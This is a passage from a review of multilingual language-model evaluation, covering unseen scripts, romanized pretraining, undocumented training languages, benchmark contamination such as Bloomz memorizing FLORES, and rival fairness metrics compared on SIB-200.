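Differences in fine-tuning may explain part of XLM-R's low score. Its results come from Adelani and colleagues, who trained it for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) at a single learning rate. Kesen and colleagues tried three learning rates for their own models and allowed far longer training. They also ran each setting several times and kept the three runs with the best validation scores, which hides runs where training failed. Even the best three can include a failed run, as in Assamese, where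 the four-language model's score has a standard deviation of 26.7 points.

XLM-R also outscored the larger pixel model in at least one distant language, Kashmiri written in Arabic script, by 67.6 to 49.6. This is probably because XLM-R was pretrained on Urdu.

The failure in new scripts also strongly affects the overall averages. In the six languages with scripts new to all models, the larger pixel model leads XLM-R by 48.8 to 16.3. In the other fourteen languages of the "unseen scripts" group, XLM-R leads by 78.3 to 54.8, because its pretraining covered most of them. The near-tie on SIB-200 would disappear with a different mix of languages. In dependency parsing, the sixteen-language pixel model averages 75.7 in six unseen scripts and XLM-R averages 72.0, but only because XLM-R scores 13.0 in Coptic. Without Coptic, XLM-R would lead by about ten points.

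XLM-R's lead in the languages it was pretrained on is also poor evidence that tokens work better than images. Its pretraining data included about 55 billion tokens of English alone, while the multilingual pixel models' data included about 2.5 billion words of English.

### Pretraining on romanized text

Another way to deal with unseen scripts is to keep the tokenizer and convert all text to one alphabet. In August 2026, *One Form to Transfer Them All* compared native-script, romanized and International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA) versions of the same pretraining data in eight languages: English, Spanish, Russian, Polish, Hindi, Urdu, Tamil and Malayalam. The researchers trained generative models of three sizes on each version.

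They then tested the models on four unseen languages. The native-script model had seen the scripts used by French and Arabic (Arabic script through Urdu), but not those used by Bengali and Greek. One of the tests was MASSIVE, in which a model has to recognize what a user is asking for. The table shows average F1 scores for the largest models, which have about a billion parameters.

| Fine-tuned in the test language? | Pretraining text | French and Arabic | Bengali and Greek |
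|---|---|---|---|
| No | Native scripts | 25.9 | 7.6 |
| No | Romanized | 28.8 | 25.3 |
| Yes | Native scripts | 62.5 | 60.3 |
| Yes | Romanized | 70.2 | 70.7 |

Without fine-tuning in the test language, the native-script model scored 18 points lower in the unseen scripts than in the seen ones. After fine-tuning, the difference was two points. As on XNLI, fine-tuning in the test language hides most of the disadvantage.

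The native-script model scores 60.3 in Bengali and Greek, while XLM-R scores near random in N'Ko and Tibetan. The native-script model's tokenizer can break any character into bytes, so unfamiliar letters still reach the network. The tasks and amounts of training data differ, but the comparison suggests that losing the characters does more harm than never having seen the script.

Romanization has benefits beyond removing the difference between the scripts. French was already in Latin letters, and its score still rose from 67.5 to 75.6 after fine-tuning. The model pretrained on IPA averaged 67.5 over the four unseen languages, between 61.4 for native scripts and 70.4 for romanized text.

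In the same study, the eight seen languages average 82.9 with native scripts and 84.9 with romanized text, so the seen-unseen differences are 21.5 and 14.5 points. Both differences are probably too high because the researchers fine-tuned one model on all the seen languages together but a separate model, with less data, for each unseen language. The seven-point reduction from romanization is more reliable because this problem affects both differences. Unlike the pixel experiments, the study never adds Bengali or Greek to the pretraining data, so it can't show how much of the remaining difference that would remove.

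Romanizing only during fine-tuning did not work nearly as well. Fine-tuning the native-script model on romanized MASSIVE data lowered its average from 82.9 to 64.0 in the seen languages and from 61.4 to 57.5 in the unseen ones. On XNLI, the same change raised the average in unseen languages by about a point. Romanization also loses information, so a model that writes romanized Bengali or Greek needs a further step to restore the original spelling. The study did not test that step.

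## Prompted models whose training languages are not published

Kesen and colleagues knew which languages their models were pretrained on because they chose the text. For many of the large models now in use, nobody outside the company knows. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews the technical reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 models released between 2024 and 2026. These documents describe the languages in the training text for nine of the 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, but for none of the eight closed models. A claim that a closed model was not pretrained on a language is therefore a guess from indirect evidence.

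People also prompt these models instead of fine-tuning them on labelled examples. They write an instruction, and the model generates an answer. The model can therefore no longer become familiar with the test language through hundreds of thousands of translated training pairs. But the score now also depends on whether the model follows the instruction and answers in a form that the scoring program accepts.

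### Other languages in "English" training text

Even a published list of training languages can be wrong. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, examined six text collections that developers had used to pretrain supposedly English models. They ran a language-identification program on every line of each collection except C4, the largest, for which they used a 14% sample. The amount of non-English text ranged from about 300,000 tokens in a collection of books to an estimated 406 million in C4, even though its makers had filtered out non-English pages.

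The program makes mistakes, so they also read 200 of the flagged lines from each collection. Four of the 200 lines from C4 were actually English or not language at all, compared with 77 of the 200 from a collection of stories.

The table shows how many tokens of some languages they found in the pretraining text of two English models, BERT and RoBERTa.

| Language | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.8 billion | 28.3 billion |
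| Albanian | 3,300 | 42.5 million |
| Spanish | 233,200 | 40.3 million |
| Hindi | 6,700 | 1.6 million |
| Swahili | 60 | 48,500 |
| Basque | 104 | 7,000 |
| All languages except English | 1.3 million | 222 million |

Less than 1% of RoBERTa's pretraining text is not English, but that is still 222 million tokens. To see whether such text matters, Blevins and Zettlemoyer trained a small classifier to label parts of speech from each model's internal representations, keeping the model's weights fixed. They then correlated accuracy in each language with the amount of text in that language in the model's pretraining data. The rank correlation was 0.59 for the smaller RoBERTa and 0.67 for the larger one, but only 0.31 to 0.34 for BERT and 0.13 for T5, Google's model pretrained on C4.

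They attribute the weak correlations to the tokenizers. RoBERTa's tokenizer can fall back on bytes, while T5's turns about 40% of the tokens in Arabic and Greek into unknown tokens, so T5 could learn little from stray text in those languages. When they controlled for script, T5's correlation rose to 0.31.

Fine-tuning the models on each language instead shrank RoBERTa's average shortfall against XLM-R Base from 12.5 points to 2.65. As with the pixel models on XNLI, training on the task in the test language hid most of the difference in pretraining.

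These are correlations, and the languages with the most stray text also tend to be European and written in Latin script. The direct test would be to pretrain the same model again without the stray text. Blevins and Zettlemoyer think this is close to impossible at scale, because the filters miss too much.

*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares models pretrained with and without documents that contain more than one language, which made up 2% of the text. Without them, BLEU scores for translation fell by 56%, but performance on question answering across languages and general reasoning hardly changed. This suggests that the effect of a small amount of text depends on the task, but it doesn't show what a model would do with no foreign text at all, because the experiment kept documents written entirely in one foreign language.

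Mislabelled languages usually make a seen-unseen difference look too small. Suppose the true difference is $D$, a share $e$ of the languages labelled unseen are really seen, and a share $f$ of those labelled seen are really unseen. If each misplaced language scores like its true group, the measured difference is

$$D_{\text{measured}} = (1 - e - f)\,D$$

If the true gap is 30 points but a fifth of the "unseen" languages were actually in the training data, researchers would measure a gap of 24 points. The bias is probably smaller in practice, because text included by accident rarely gives a model as much exposure to a language as text included deliberately.

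### Guessing at exposure

When a model's training languages are not published, researchers use other evidence to estimate how much of a language was in its training data. The most common choice is the resource class of Joshi and colleagues, although Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal found it only weakly related to GPT-3's training text. It also groups together languages on which models perform very differently. Among class 0 languages in SIB-200, Adelani and colleagues found that XLM-R's accuracy was at least 20 points lower in African languages than in those of other continents. Another 28 SIB-200 languages have no class.

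The amount of text a language has in a public web corpus is a more direct measure. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) measures how much text FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages, contains in 14 African languages relative to English, and compares this with GPT-4o's scores in topic classification and translation. But FineWeb is not GPT-4o's training text, and two English-centred collections can contain very different amounts of other languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer counted 42.5 million Albanian tokens in a news collection but only 14,400 in their larger sample of C4. For Korean, they counted 8,000 tokens in the news collection and 4.1 million in the C4 sample.

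Anyone can measure tokens per word on a closed model, since companies charge by the token and report the count. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* joins SIB-200 sentences into blocks of about 6,000 characters before counting tokens, because the hidden tokens the service adds to every request would dominate the count for a single short sentence.

The number of tokens per word depends as much on a language's spelling and grammar as on the model's exposure to it. XLM-R was pretrained on plenty of Finnish and Vietnamese, but its tokenizer uses 2.24 tokens per word in Finnish and 1.16 in Vietnamese, because Finnish words are long and Vietnamese is written with spaces between syllables. The count can also be low because the tokenizer can't represent the text. T5's tokenizer uses 1.82 tokens per word for Greek, slightly fewer than the 1.85 for German, but 40% of the Greek tokens are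 unknown tokens.

*Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* measures how similarly a model represents a sentence and its English translation, and finds moderate to strong correlations with SIB-200 scores. This similarity reflects what the model has learned from any source, which is arguably more useful to know than whether a language was listed in its training data. However, measuring it requires open weights.

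### Text-prediction loss

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The less probable the token that actually follows, the higher the loss, so a low loss on text in a language suggests that the model has seen a lot of it. The difficulty is comparing the figure between languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a study from August, tests six ways of doing so and recommends the simplest, which is to add up the loss over a whole sentence $s$ of $n$ tokens:

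$$L(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

The sentences have to be translations of one another, so that the model is predicting the same content in every language.

The usual measure, perplexity, is $e^{L(s)/n}$, where $L(s)$ is the total loss on sentence $s$ and $n$ is its number of tokens. For the same total loss, perplexity is lower when the tokenizer cuts words into more pieces. In an invented example, an English sentence has 20 tokens and a total loss of 60, or 3 per token, so its perplexity is about 20. Its translation has 60 tokens and a total loss of 120, or 2 per token, so its perplexity is about 7. Judged by perplexity, the model is much better at the second language, even though its total loss on the same message is twice as high.

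Dividing the loss by characters or bytes instead avoids the effect of the tokenizer, but the result then depends on the writing system. Chinese uses few characters per sentence, so its loss per character looks high. A Khmer character takes three bytes where an English letter takes one, so Khmer's loss per byte looks low.

The experiment used 50 small models, each pretrained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes. The training text had the same content in all ten languages, about 20 million words each. The rankings by perplexity mostly followed the number of tokens (correlation of −0.93), and those by loss per byte followed the number of bytes (−0.94). The summed loss did not correlate significantly with the number of tokens, bytes or characters.

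That last test could easily have missed a moderate bias. With ten languages, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 in either direction to be significant, and the one between summed loss and characters was −0.38.

A check on BLOOM, an open multilingual model with a published list of languages, is more persuasive. Russian made up very little of BLOOM's training text but had the best perplexity of the four languages tested, because the tokenizer breaks it into so many pieces. Chinese had the second-largest share of the four but the worst loss per byte. Only the summed loss ranked the four languages in order of how much training text they had.

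On small samples, the choice between two German translations of the same English text could change which language ranked higher, and the ranking became stable only at around 500 sentences. The method also assumes that languages need about the same amount of information to express the same thing, which linguists dispute. For closed models, many commercial services don't give users the probabilities of the text they send in, which the method needs.

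### Test items in the training data

Comparing languages by summed loss requires parallel text, and the obvious source is FLORES-200. SIB-200 takes its sentences from FLORES-200, as does Belebele, a reading-comprehension test in 122 language variants, for its passages. FLORES-200 has been public since 2022, and if a model was trained on its sentences, the loss will be too low and the scores on both benchmarks may be too high.

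At least one model was certainly trained on test sentences. The documented fine-tuning data for Bloomz, the fine-tuned version of BLOOM, included FLORES-200. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Bloomz translate 997 FLORES sentences between all pairs of 15 languages. It scored 40 to 90 BLEU when translating into eight of those languages, and a score of 40 is already good. On two other test sets, its translations from English into Malayalam, Odia and Tamil scored close to zero. It had memorized the FLORES sentences and could not really translate into these languages.

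Bloomz produced the memorized sentences whatever the source language. Even when translating from Ewe and Māori, which it had not been trained on, it scored above 10 BLEU into some languages, higher than Llama 3.1, the comparison model. Tan and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on FLORES translations between English and ten other languages until it had memorized them. Its BLEU scores rose by up to 16 points on most pairs it had never been trained on, such as French to Tamil.

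Names seem to be one trigger for memorized translations. Replacing all the names in a sentence lowered Bloomz's score by 10 to 20 points. Llama's score also fell by about 10, because a translation with new names can't match the old reference, so at most half of Bloomz's drop is a sign of memorization.

This affects some of the SIB-200 results, because five of the models that Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal compared are versions of Bloomz. Bloomz could not have memorized the answers from FLORES, which has no topic labels, but if it linked an Ewe sentence to the English version it had memorized, it would find the topic much more easily.

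Other experiments went in the opposite direction, from a translation to the English original. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, trained two models on translated test questions and tested them in English. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, Llama 3 rose from 63.8% to 80.6% after training on the Spanish version and to 65.3% after training on the German one. On a mathematics test, it rose from 42.0% to at least 81.7% with each of seven training languages. On a science test, training on the Chinese or Korean version lowered its score. The training was deliberately extreme, and accidental leakage would have a smaller effect.

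Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) got a similar result with Arabic in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*. Adding Arabic translations of the test questions to the training data raised English MMLU scores for all four models, by 2.8 to 11.3 points. Two standard detection methods, applied to the English questions, did not consistently detect the contamination. Scores did not rise consistently on XQuAD, where the model receives a paragraph containing the answer. Topic classification and NLI also supply the text needed to answer, so leaked text may help less on those tasks than on knowledge questions.

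For NLI, even the labels have leaked into training data. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) finds 1,047 of the 1,050 English pairs in AfriXNLI, the African version of XNLI, word for word in XNLI's development and test sets. One of the models it tests on AfriXNLI had been fine-tuned on the XNLI development set, according to the model's documentation. Another had been fine-tuned on unspecified parts of NLI data in 15 languages.

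### What the audit's leakage tests found

In October 2026, Uppadhyay and colleagues collected earlier evidence of leakage and ran two tests on seven open models. The first, STAMP, compares a model's results on the original items with its results on nine paraphrases of each. A model that does suspiciously better on the original wording has probably seen it. The table shows the share of model-language pairs that STAMP flagged, next to the number of models that earlier studies had flagged.

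| Benchmark | Earlier studies | STAMP |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X (paraphrases) | 9 of 10 models | 67.9% |
| MGSM (mathematics) | not tested | 45.5% |
| AfriMGSM (mathematics) | not tested | 21.0% |
| XNLI | 7 of 10 models | not tested |
| FLORES | 7 of 7 models | 1.2% |
| Global MMLU (knowledge) | not tested | 1.7% |
| MILU (knowledge, Indian languages) | not tested | 0.0% |

The two methods disagree about FLORES. STAMP flags a combination when the result would occur less than 5% of the time by chance, so it should flag up to 5% of clean ones. Its rate of 1.2% is therefore no evidence of leakage, but the rate may be low because the test rarely detects leakage in this material. The earlier studies count Llama 3.1 among the seven contaminated models, for example, while STAMP flags it in three of 204 languages and Tan and colleagues use it as their clean comparison.

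The second test is a five-option quiz in which the model has to pick the original item. The other options are slightly altered versions of it and "none of these", so chance is 20%. Average accuracy was 32.6% for PAWS-X and 30.9% for MGSM, and close to or below chance for the other six benchmarks. Accuracy was higher in English than in other languages (45.7% against 15.3% on AfriMGSM). If that reflects real leakage, English scores are inflated more than the others, and the transfer gap looks wider than it is.

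A low score on a quiz that asks a model to pick out the original benchmark question from altered versions may not mean the model never saw the question. Another language model writes the altered versions, and in Amharic they were so close to the original that the quiz was nearly unsolvable. Uppadhyay and colleagues point out that low-resource languages can therefore appear uncontaminated only because the test is weak there. The benchmark's name, which is included in the prompt, can also affect the result. When the team presented the same 100 English questions under the name MGSM instead of AfriMGSM, one model's recognition rate changed by 23 points.

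None of these tests covers a closed model, and benchmark leakage seems to be growing. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that some recent models can reproduce complete test questions and answers from 20 benchmarks before any fine-tuning. Giving no credit for those items changed the models' ranking.

### GPT-4 on SIB-200 in 2023

In the best-known test of a prompted model on SIB-200, now three years old, Adelani and colleagues gave GPT-4 each test sentence with a short English question that listed the topics, and no solved examples. GPT-4 scored 76.6% in English. Its average across languages was 48.7% when weighted by language family and 52.6% when each language counted equally, which put it 28 and 24 points below English, respectively.

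| Language or family | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | XLM-R, fine-tuned on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8 | 76.6 | 92.1 |
| Indo-European (79 languages) | 55.3 | 66.6 | 82.4 |
| Basque | 55.3 | 53.1 | 89.2 |
| Atlantic-Congo (34) | 29.2 | 29.2 | 41.4 |
| Quechua | 36.2 | 18.5 | 46.3 |
| Nilotic (5) | 16.1 | 10.1 | 34.8 |
| Aymara | 15.9 | 6.6 | 39.1 |

XLM-R, a far smaller model, did better in every row. GPT-4 scored below 70% in 132 languages, and XLM-R did so in 81.

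Part of the gap between GPT-4 and XLM-R has nothing to do with language. GPT-4 was 15 points behind even in English, where it had surely seen more text. XLM-R had 701 examples of how the annotators separated topics such as geography and travel, whereas GPT-4 had only the topic names. The examples mattered because the annotators often disagreed with each other. GPT-4's prompt also began "Is this a piece of news regarding", which invites a yes or no answer, and listed science and technology separately, although the benchmark treats them as one topic.

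The lowest scores must have another cause. Geography is the rarest topic, with 17 of the 204 test sentences, so a program that always answered "geography" would score 8.3%, more than the 6.6% GPT-4 scored in Aymara. Most likely GPT-4 often gave no usable label, for instance by saying it could not understand the sentence. If GPT-3.5 guessed more often, that would also explain why it did better than GPT-4 in Aymara and Quechua despite being the weaker model.

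Answers that match no label account for little of the overall gap, at least where they are easy to spot. Four language families (Aymaran, Nilotic, Mande and Quechuan) scored below the 25% a model would get by always answering "science/technology". Raising all four to 25% would lift the average by only 2.5 points. Unusable answers may have lowered scores in other languages too, but we can't tell how often from the accuracies alone. Papers on prompted models should report the share of answers that match no label.

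### The gap in newer models

Later studies show a smaller gap in languages with a fair amount of text, but a large one in many others. None of the studies below repeats GPT-4's test on a newer closed model in all 205 languages, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* covers 14 African languages and seven tasks, and every model did better in English than on average in the African languages. But in topic classification, Google's Gemini 2.0 did about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. XLM-R, by contrast, did badly in Kinyarwanda even after being fine-tuned in it.

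In *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, recent open models also do reasonably well on SIB-200, and the lowest score is Ministral 3's in Amharic. *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026) adds Piedmontese, a language from north-western Italy that SIB-200 lacks. It describes the scores as generally lower than in the three other languages tested but still comparable. The test has only 75 sentences, so an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of almost ten points, and a sizeable gap could go unnoticed.

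The next table gives the clearest recent figures for closed models.

| Model and test | Higher score | Lower score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, engineering exam | English | Persian | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.2, fact-checking | English, 97.5 | Mean of ten African languages, 81.9 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, round-trip translation | High-resource languages, 91.0 | Low-resource languages, 75.4 | 15.6 |

*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four models on 433 exam questions in both languages. Grok 4 had the largest gap between the languages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.2 points higher in Persian. The difference across all four models was not significant. Persian has plenty of text on the web, so these results are not evidence about unseen languages.

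*AfrIFact* (2026) tested models on fact-checking claims when given the evidence. GPT-5.2's lowest score was 71.2 in Swahili, compared with 80.2 in Oromo and 79.2 in Wolof. Swahili has far more text on the web than either, so exposure can't fully explain the scores. Differences between the test items may contribute.

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate text through a series of languages and back, and graded the final text. The choice of model mattered most here. On the series of African and South American languages, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 43.7, second to Gemini 3 Flash. Errors accumulate over successive translations, so the gap is wider than it would be for a single translation.

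GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash are no longer their developers' newest models, and the gap may have narrowed since. Companies' own documents are of limited help because, as Uppadhyay and colleagues found, 35% of the 23 releases reported no multilingual benchmark, and only one of the eight closed models came with a list of the languages tested.

### When the prompt makes the gap

The way researchers run the test can create or hide a gap. In AfrIFact, AfriqueQwen-14B, an open model adapted to African languages, scored 35.4 in English and an average of 35.0 in the African languages under one condition, and 99.9 and 71.2 under the other. Its gap was therefore 0.4 points under the first condition and 28.7 under the second. The first gap is small only because the model failed in English as well as in the African languages. GPT-5.2's gap was about 16 points under both conditions, which makes it much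 more credible.

The format of a model's answers can also lower its score in a language it knows well. In the Piedmontese study, EuroLLM, a small European model, lost points in French because it often listed all the topics or added long explanations. Its score is therefore not a reliable measure of its French.

SIB-200's labels are in English, so most researchers also write the instruction in English. This keeps the instruction constant across languages, but it means that only the non-English prompts mix two languages. Solved examples in the prompt help show the answer format and what the labels mean. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* uses seven, one for each topic.

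### Does translate-train still have a role?

On SIB-200 in 2023, XLM-R averaged 75.9% when Adelani and colleagues fine-tuned it on 701 human-translated sentences per language, 27 points more than prompted GPT-4. Much of that lead came from having labelled examples at all, since XLM-R fine-tuned only on English was already 20 points ahead. Fine-tuning on the target language added the other seven.

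The case for translating training data is weaker with current models. A model that can translate the data well into a language can probably also do the task in that language directly. A small model trained on the translations then has no ability that the large one lacks, but it is cheaper to run, works offline and keeps text private. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) argues for a related approach in low-resource languages, in which the large model writes the training examples itself instead of classifying.

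Translate-train may still help in languages that large models handle badly. XLM-R gained about 20 points from training on the almost unreadable Quechua and Guaraní that crude translation systems produced in 2021, though much of that gain may have come from cues in the hypothesis. Whether such training would beat a good prompt to a current model is an open question.

Fine-tuning the large model itself on translated data is riskier. When Keinan and Tsarfaty tried it with Hebrew NLI, the strongest models improved on the translated test set but got much worse on test sets built from existing Hebrew data.

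## What the disparities mean for fairness: an audit of 51 benchmarks

Scores for newer models suggest that the gap is shrinking in at least some languages. How far to trust that depends on how many languages and which tasks researchers test. Uppadhyay and colleagues counted the languages and tasks in 51 multilingual benchmarks, which contain 242 datasets in 219 languages, and also looked for leaked test items. They used a language model to extract the details of each benchmark from its documentation, then checked them by hand.

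### Many languages, few tests

Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in at least 19 datasets. At the other extreme, 36% of the languages appear in only one. (The paper also puts the number of such languages at 48, which would be 22% of 219, so the true share may be lower.)

The range of tasks is just as uneven. Uppadhyay and colleagues sorted the datasets into 15 kinds of task. The ten languages in resource class 5 have tests for a median of 14 kinds, while the 160 languages in classes 0 to 2 typically have tests for one to three. In class 0, translation makes up 29% of the entries (an entry is one dataset in one language), and sentiment analysis and other classification make up 25%. Coding, safety and instruction following each account for about 1%.

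Translators produced 56% of all entries from English text. Another 36% were written in the language itself, and the remaining 8% are partly adapted. The share of original text is highest in sub-Saharan Africa, where researchers have built several datasets from scratch for particular languages. Benchmarks that cover many regions at once tend to have less content grounded in local culture.

The paper's finding that Oceanic languages are entirely absent looks wrong, because FLORES, one of the datasets in its leakage analysis, includes Māori, Samoan and Fijian.

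These figures limit what we can conclude from a shrinking gap. If a language's score rises on its only dataset, we can't use a second one to check whether the model got better at the language or its developers trained it on leaked test items. Even several datasets may not be enough, because some share sources. FLORES-200, SIB-200 and Belebele draw on the same texts, so a language could have three datasets that all rest on one set of translations.

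The narrow range of tasks also limits what the benchmarks can show. Even if the gap in topic classification closes for a class 0 language, that isn't evidence that a model can write code from instructions in that language or that it will refuse a dangerous request. A convincing claim that a gap is closing would name the languages and tasks, keep both fixed over time, and use at least two datasets with different source texts. By the audit's lower count, more than a fifth of the 219 languages don't have a second dataset of any kind.

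### Rival standards of fairness

Even a perfect measurement of the gap would not settle whether a model is fair. In *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, Choudhury and Deshpande (2021) consider a choice between two models. On XNLI, one is better in ten languages, the other is better in three, and they tie in two. The choice would be easy if one model were at least as good as the other in every language. Otherwise, it depends on a principle of fairness, and they found that papers usually compare averages without justifying the use of averages.

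The strictest principle is that scores should be equal across languages. *Assessing Multilingual Fairness in Pre-trained Multimodal Representations* (2021) applies it to a model that matches captions to images, and treats differences in accuracy between languages as a violation of fairness between groups. The transfer gap is based on the same ideal, but it averages over the languages other than English, so it can hide large differences among them.

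Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, propose the Gini coefficient instead, which economists use to measure income inequality. For $n$ languages with scores $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ and mean score $\bar{s}$, a standard way to write it is

$$G = \frac{1}{2n^2\bar{s}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|s_i - s_j|$$

$G$ is 0 when all scores are equal and approaches 1 when a single language has all the performance. Khanuja and colleagues count it as an advantage that multiplying every score by the same number leaves $G$ unchanged. That makes sense for incomes, where the currency shouldn't matter, but it also means that a model whose accuracy halves in every language is as fair as before. Accuracy also has no natural zero, so $G$ depends on the baseline chosen. Scores of 90% and 60% give a $G$ of 0.10, or 0.15 if only accuracy above a 25%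 guessing rate counts.

Choudhury and Deshpande accept equal accuracy across languages as a long-term goal. They object to using it to choose models now because, with such unequal training data, this criterion can favor a model that is worse overall.

A different standard asks only for a minimum level in every language. If $c$ is the lowest acceptable score, the measure is the share of languages that reach it:

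$$F_c = \frac{\text{number of languages with } s_l \geq c}{n}$$

Adelani and colleagues use this measure informally when they count the languages in which GPT-4 scores below 70%. The measure is appealing because a classifier may be useless below some accuracy, and small gains below that level would then help nobody. But someone has to choose $c$, and that choice can change which model looks fairer.

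Choudhury and Deshpande themselves favor priority to the worst off, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. One chooses the model $m$ with the highest score in its own worst language:

$$\max_{m}\ \min_{l}\ s_l^{(m)}$$

If two models tie on their lowest score, one compares their second-lowest scores, and so on. Choudhury and Deshpande also defend this rule as the cautious choice. Suppose a developer wants the best weighted average but doesn't know how much weight each language should get. The worst case for any model is that all the weight falls on its weakest language, so the safest choice is the model whose weakest language scores highest.

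Choudhury and Deshpande apply the rule to the results that Hu and colleagues published for XTREME. In labelling parts of speech, XLM-R averages 72.6 and MMTE, a Google model trained on translation, averages 72.3. But XLM-R's lowest score is 15.9 and MMTE's is 43.1, so choosing MMTE lowers the average by 0.3 points and raises the lowest score by 27. This example is persuasive, but the results for finding names in text are not. The rule again selects MMTE, whose lowest score is 3.9 against XLM-R's 1.3. Both models have failed in those languages, and the choice lowers the average from 65.4 to 58.3. Choudhury and Deshpande advise looking at such outliers before applying any rule.

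All of these standards count languages. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, offer a way to count speakers. They divide the score in each language by the best possible score to get its utility $u_l$, and weight it by the number of speakers $p_l$:

$$M_\tau = \sum_{l} \frac{p_l^{\tau}}{\sum_{k} p_k^{\tau}}\, u_l$$

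With $\tau = 1$ every speaker counts equally, and with $\tau = 0$ every language counts equally. A language with 100 million speakers gets 100 times the weight of one with one million at $\tau = 1$, 10 times the weight at $\tau = 0.5$, and the same weight at $\tau = 0$.

The choice of $\tau$ changes which languages get priority. At $\tau = 1$, the greatest gains come from improving performance on Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which current systems already handle well. At intermediate values, priority shifts to languages such as Amharic, Bambara and Yoruba, and near zero it shifts to small ones such as Warlpiri and North Sami. At $\tau = 0$, the total also depends heavily on how many languages are tested. Blasi and colleagues count about 6,500 languages, so if untested languages count as zero, a perfect score on all fifteen XNLI languages gives a total of only 0.002.

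Research effort does not closely follow the number of speakers. Blasi and colleagues found that the approximate economic output of a language's users predicts the number of papers about it better than the number of users does. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) compares the number of available models with the number of speakers and calls for allocating resources by need.

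Khanuja and colleagues combine two standards, $M_1$ and the Gini coefficient $G$, and propose a way to spend a fixed budget for labelled data. Each batch of examples goes to the language that would produce the largest sum of the gain in $M_1$ and the reduction in $G$ across all the target languages.

### Two classifiers, ranked by each standard

The SIB-200 results show how much the choice of standard matters. The word-count classifier scores 59.9% in English and 62.8% on average, with each language family counting equally, so it has no gap in favor of English. XLM-R scores 92.1% in English and 75.9% on average, a gap of 16.2 points. Both sets of scores come from training in each language.

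The table ranks the two by each standard. The figures in every row but the first weight languages individually and are calculated from the scores Adelani and colleagues list for each one. The last row covers the 20 languages of India, including English, for which SIB-200 has test sentences and Khanuja and colleagues give speaker numbers.

| Standard | Word counts | XLM-R | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
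| Equal scores: English minus average | −2.9 | 16.2 | Word counts |
| Equal scores: Gini coefficient | 0.05 | 0.12 | Word counts |
| Minimum of 50%: languages that reach it | 202 of 205 | 181 of 205 | Word counts |
| Minimum of 70%: languages that reach it | about 16 | 143 | XLM-R |
| Worst off: lowest score | 40.8 (Chokwe) | 23.2 (N'Ko) | Word counts |
| Every language equal: mean score | 62.3 | 76.1 | XLM-R |
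| Every speaker equal: weighted mean, India | 64.9 | 89.3 | XLM-R |

The word-count classifier is fairer than XLM-R by both measures of equality, though its accuracy is mediocre in every language. XLM-R is more accurate in 155 of the 205 languages, often by 25 points or more, so switching to the classifier would leave most speakers worse off. But the other 50 languages are all missing from XLM-R's pretraining list, and in some of them it does much worse than the classifier. In Tibetan, XLM-R scores 25.0% and the classifier 72.1%, a gap hidden by XLM-R's average of 76.1%.

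Giving priority to the worst off also favors the word-count classifier, but the case for it is weaker than it looks. XLM-R's lowest scores are in the six languages whose scripts its tokenizer can't handle. Without them, its minimum is 38.1%, in Minangkabau written in Arabic script. That is within the margin of error of the word-count classifier's minimum, 40.8% in Chokwe. XLM-R does better in Chokwe, at 47.5%.

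Weighting by speakers has the opposite problem. Hindi has 44% of the total weight in the last row, so one more point of accuracy in Hindi would raise XLM-R's weighted mean by 0.44 points. XLM-R scores 24.6% in Santali, which has 7.7 million speakers in these figures, and raising that score to 100% would add only 0.37 points.

A developer could avoid choosing between the two systems by using XLM-R in the 155 languages where it is better and word counts in the other 50. Each language would then get the higher of its two scores, which would raise the mean to about 79% and the lowest score to 47.5%. These figures are slightly too high because they come from choosing the better system for each language using the test scores themselves. The mean would still be about 13 points below the English score, but lowering the English score to close that gap would help no one.

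The result also depends on which languages the benchmark includes. Dropping the six languages in unseen scripts lowers XLM-R's Gini coefficient from 0.12 to 0.10. Benchmarks tend to lack the languages in which models do worst, so they probably make performance look more equal across languages than it is.

### Cost per token

A model can be equally accurate in two languages and still cost more to use in one of them. Many commercial services charge by the token, and response time usually grows with the number of tokens. If a message takes three times as many tokens in one language as in another, a customer billed by the token pays three times as much for the same content and usually waits longer for the answer. Among inequalities between languages, this is the easiest to tie to a real effect on users, because it follows directly from the price. It directly affects developers and businesses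 that pay by the token, and affects people who use a free chatbot less directly.

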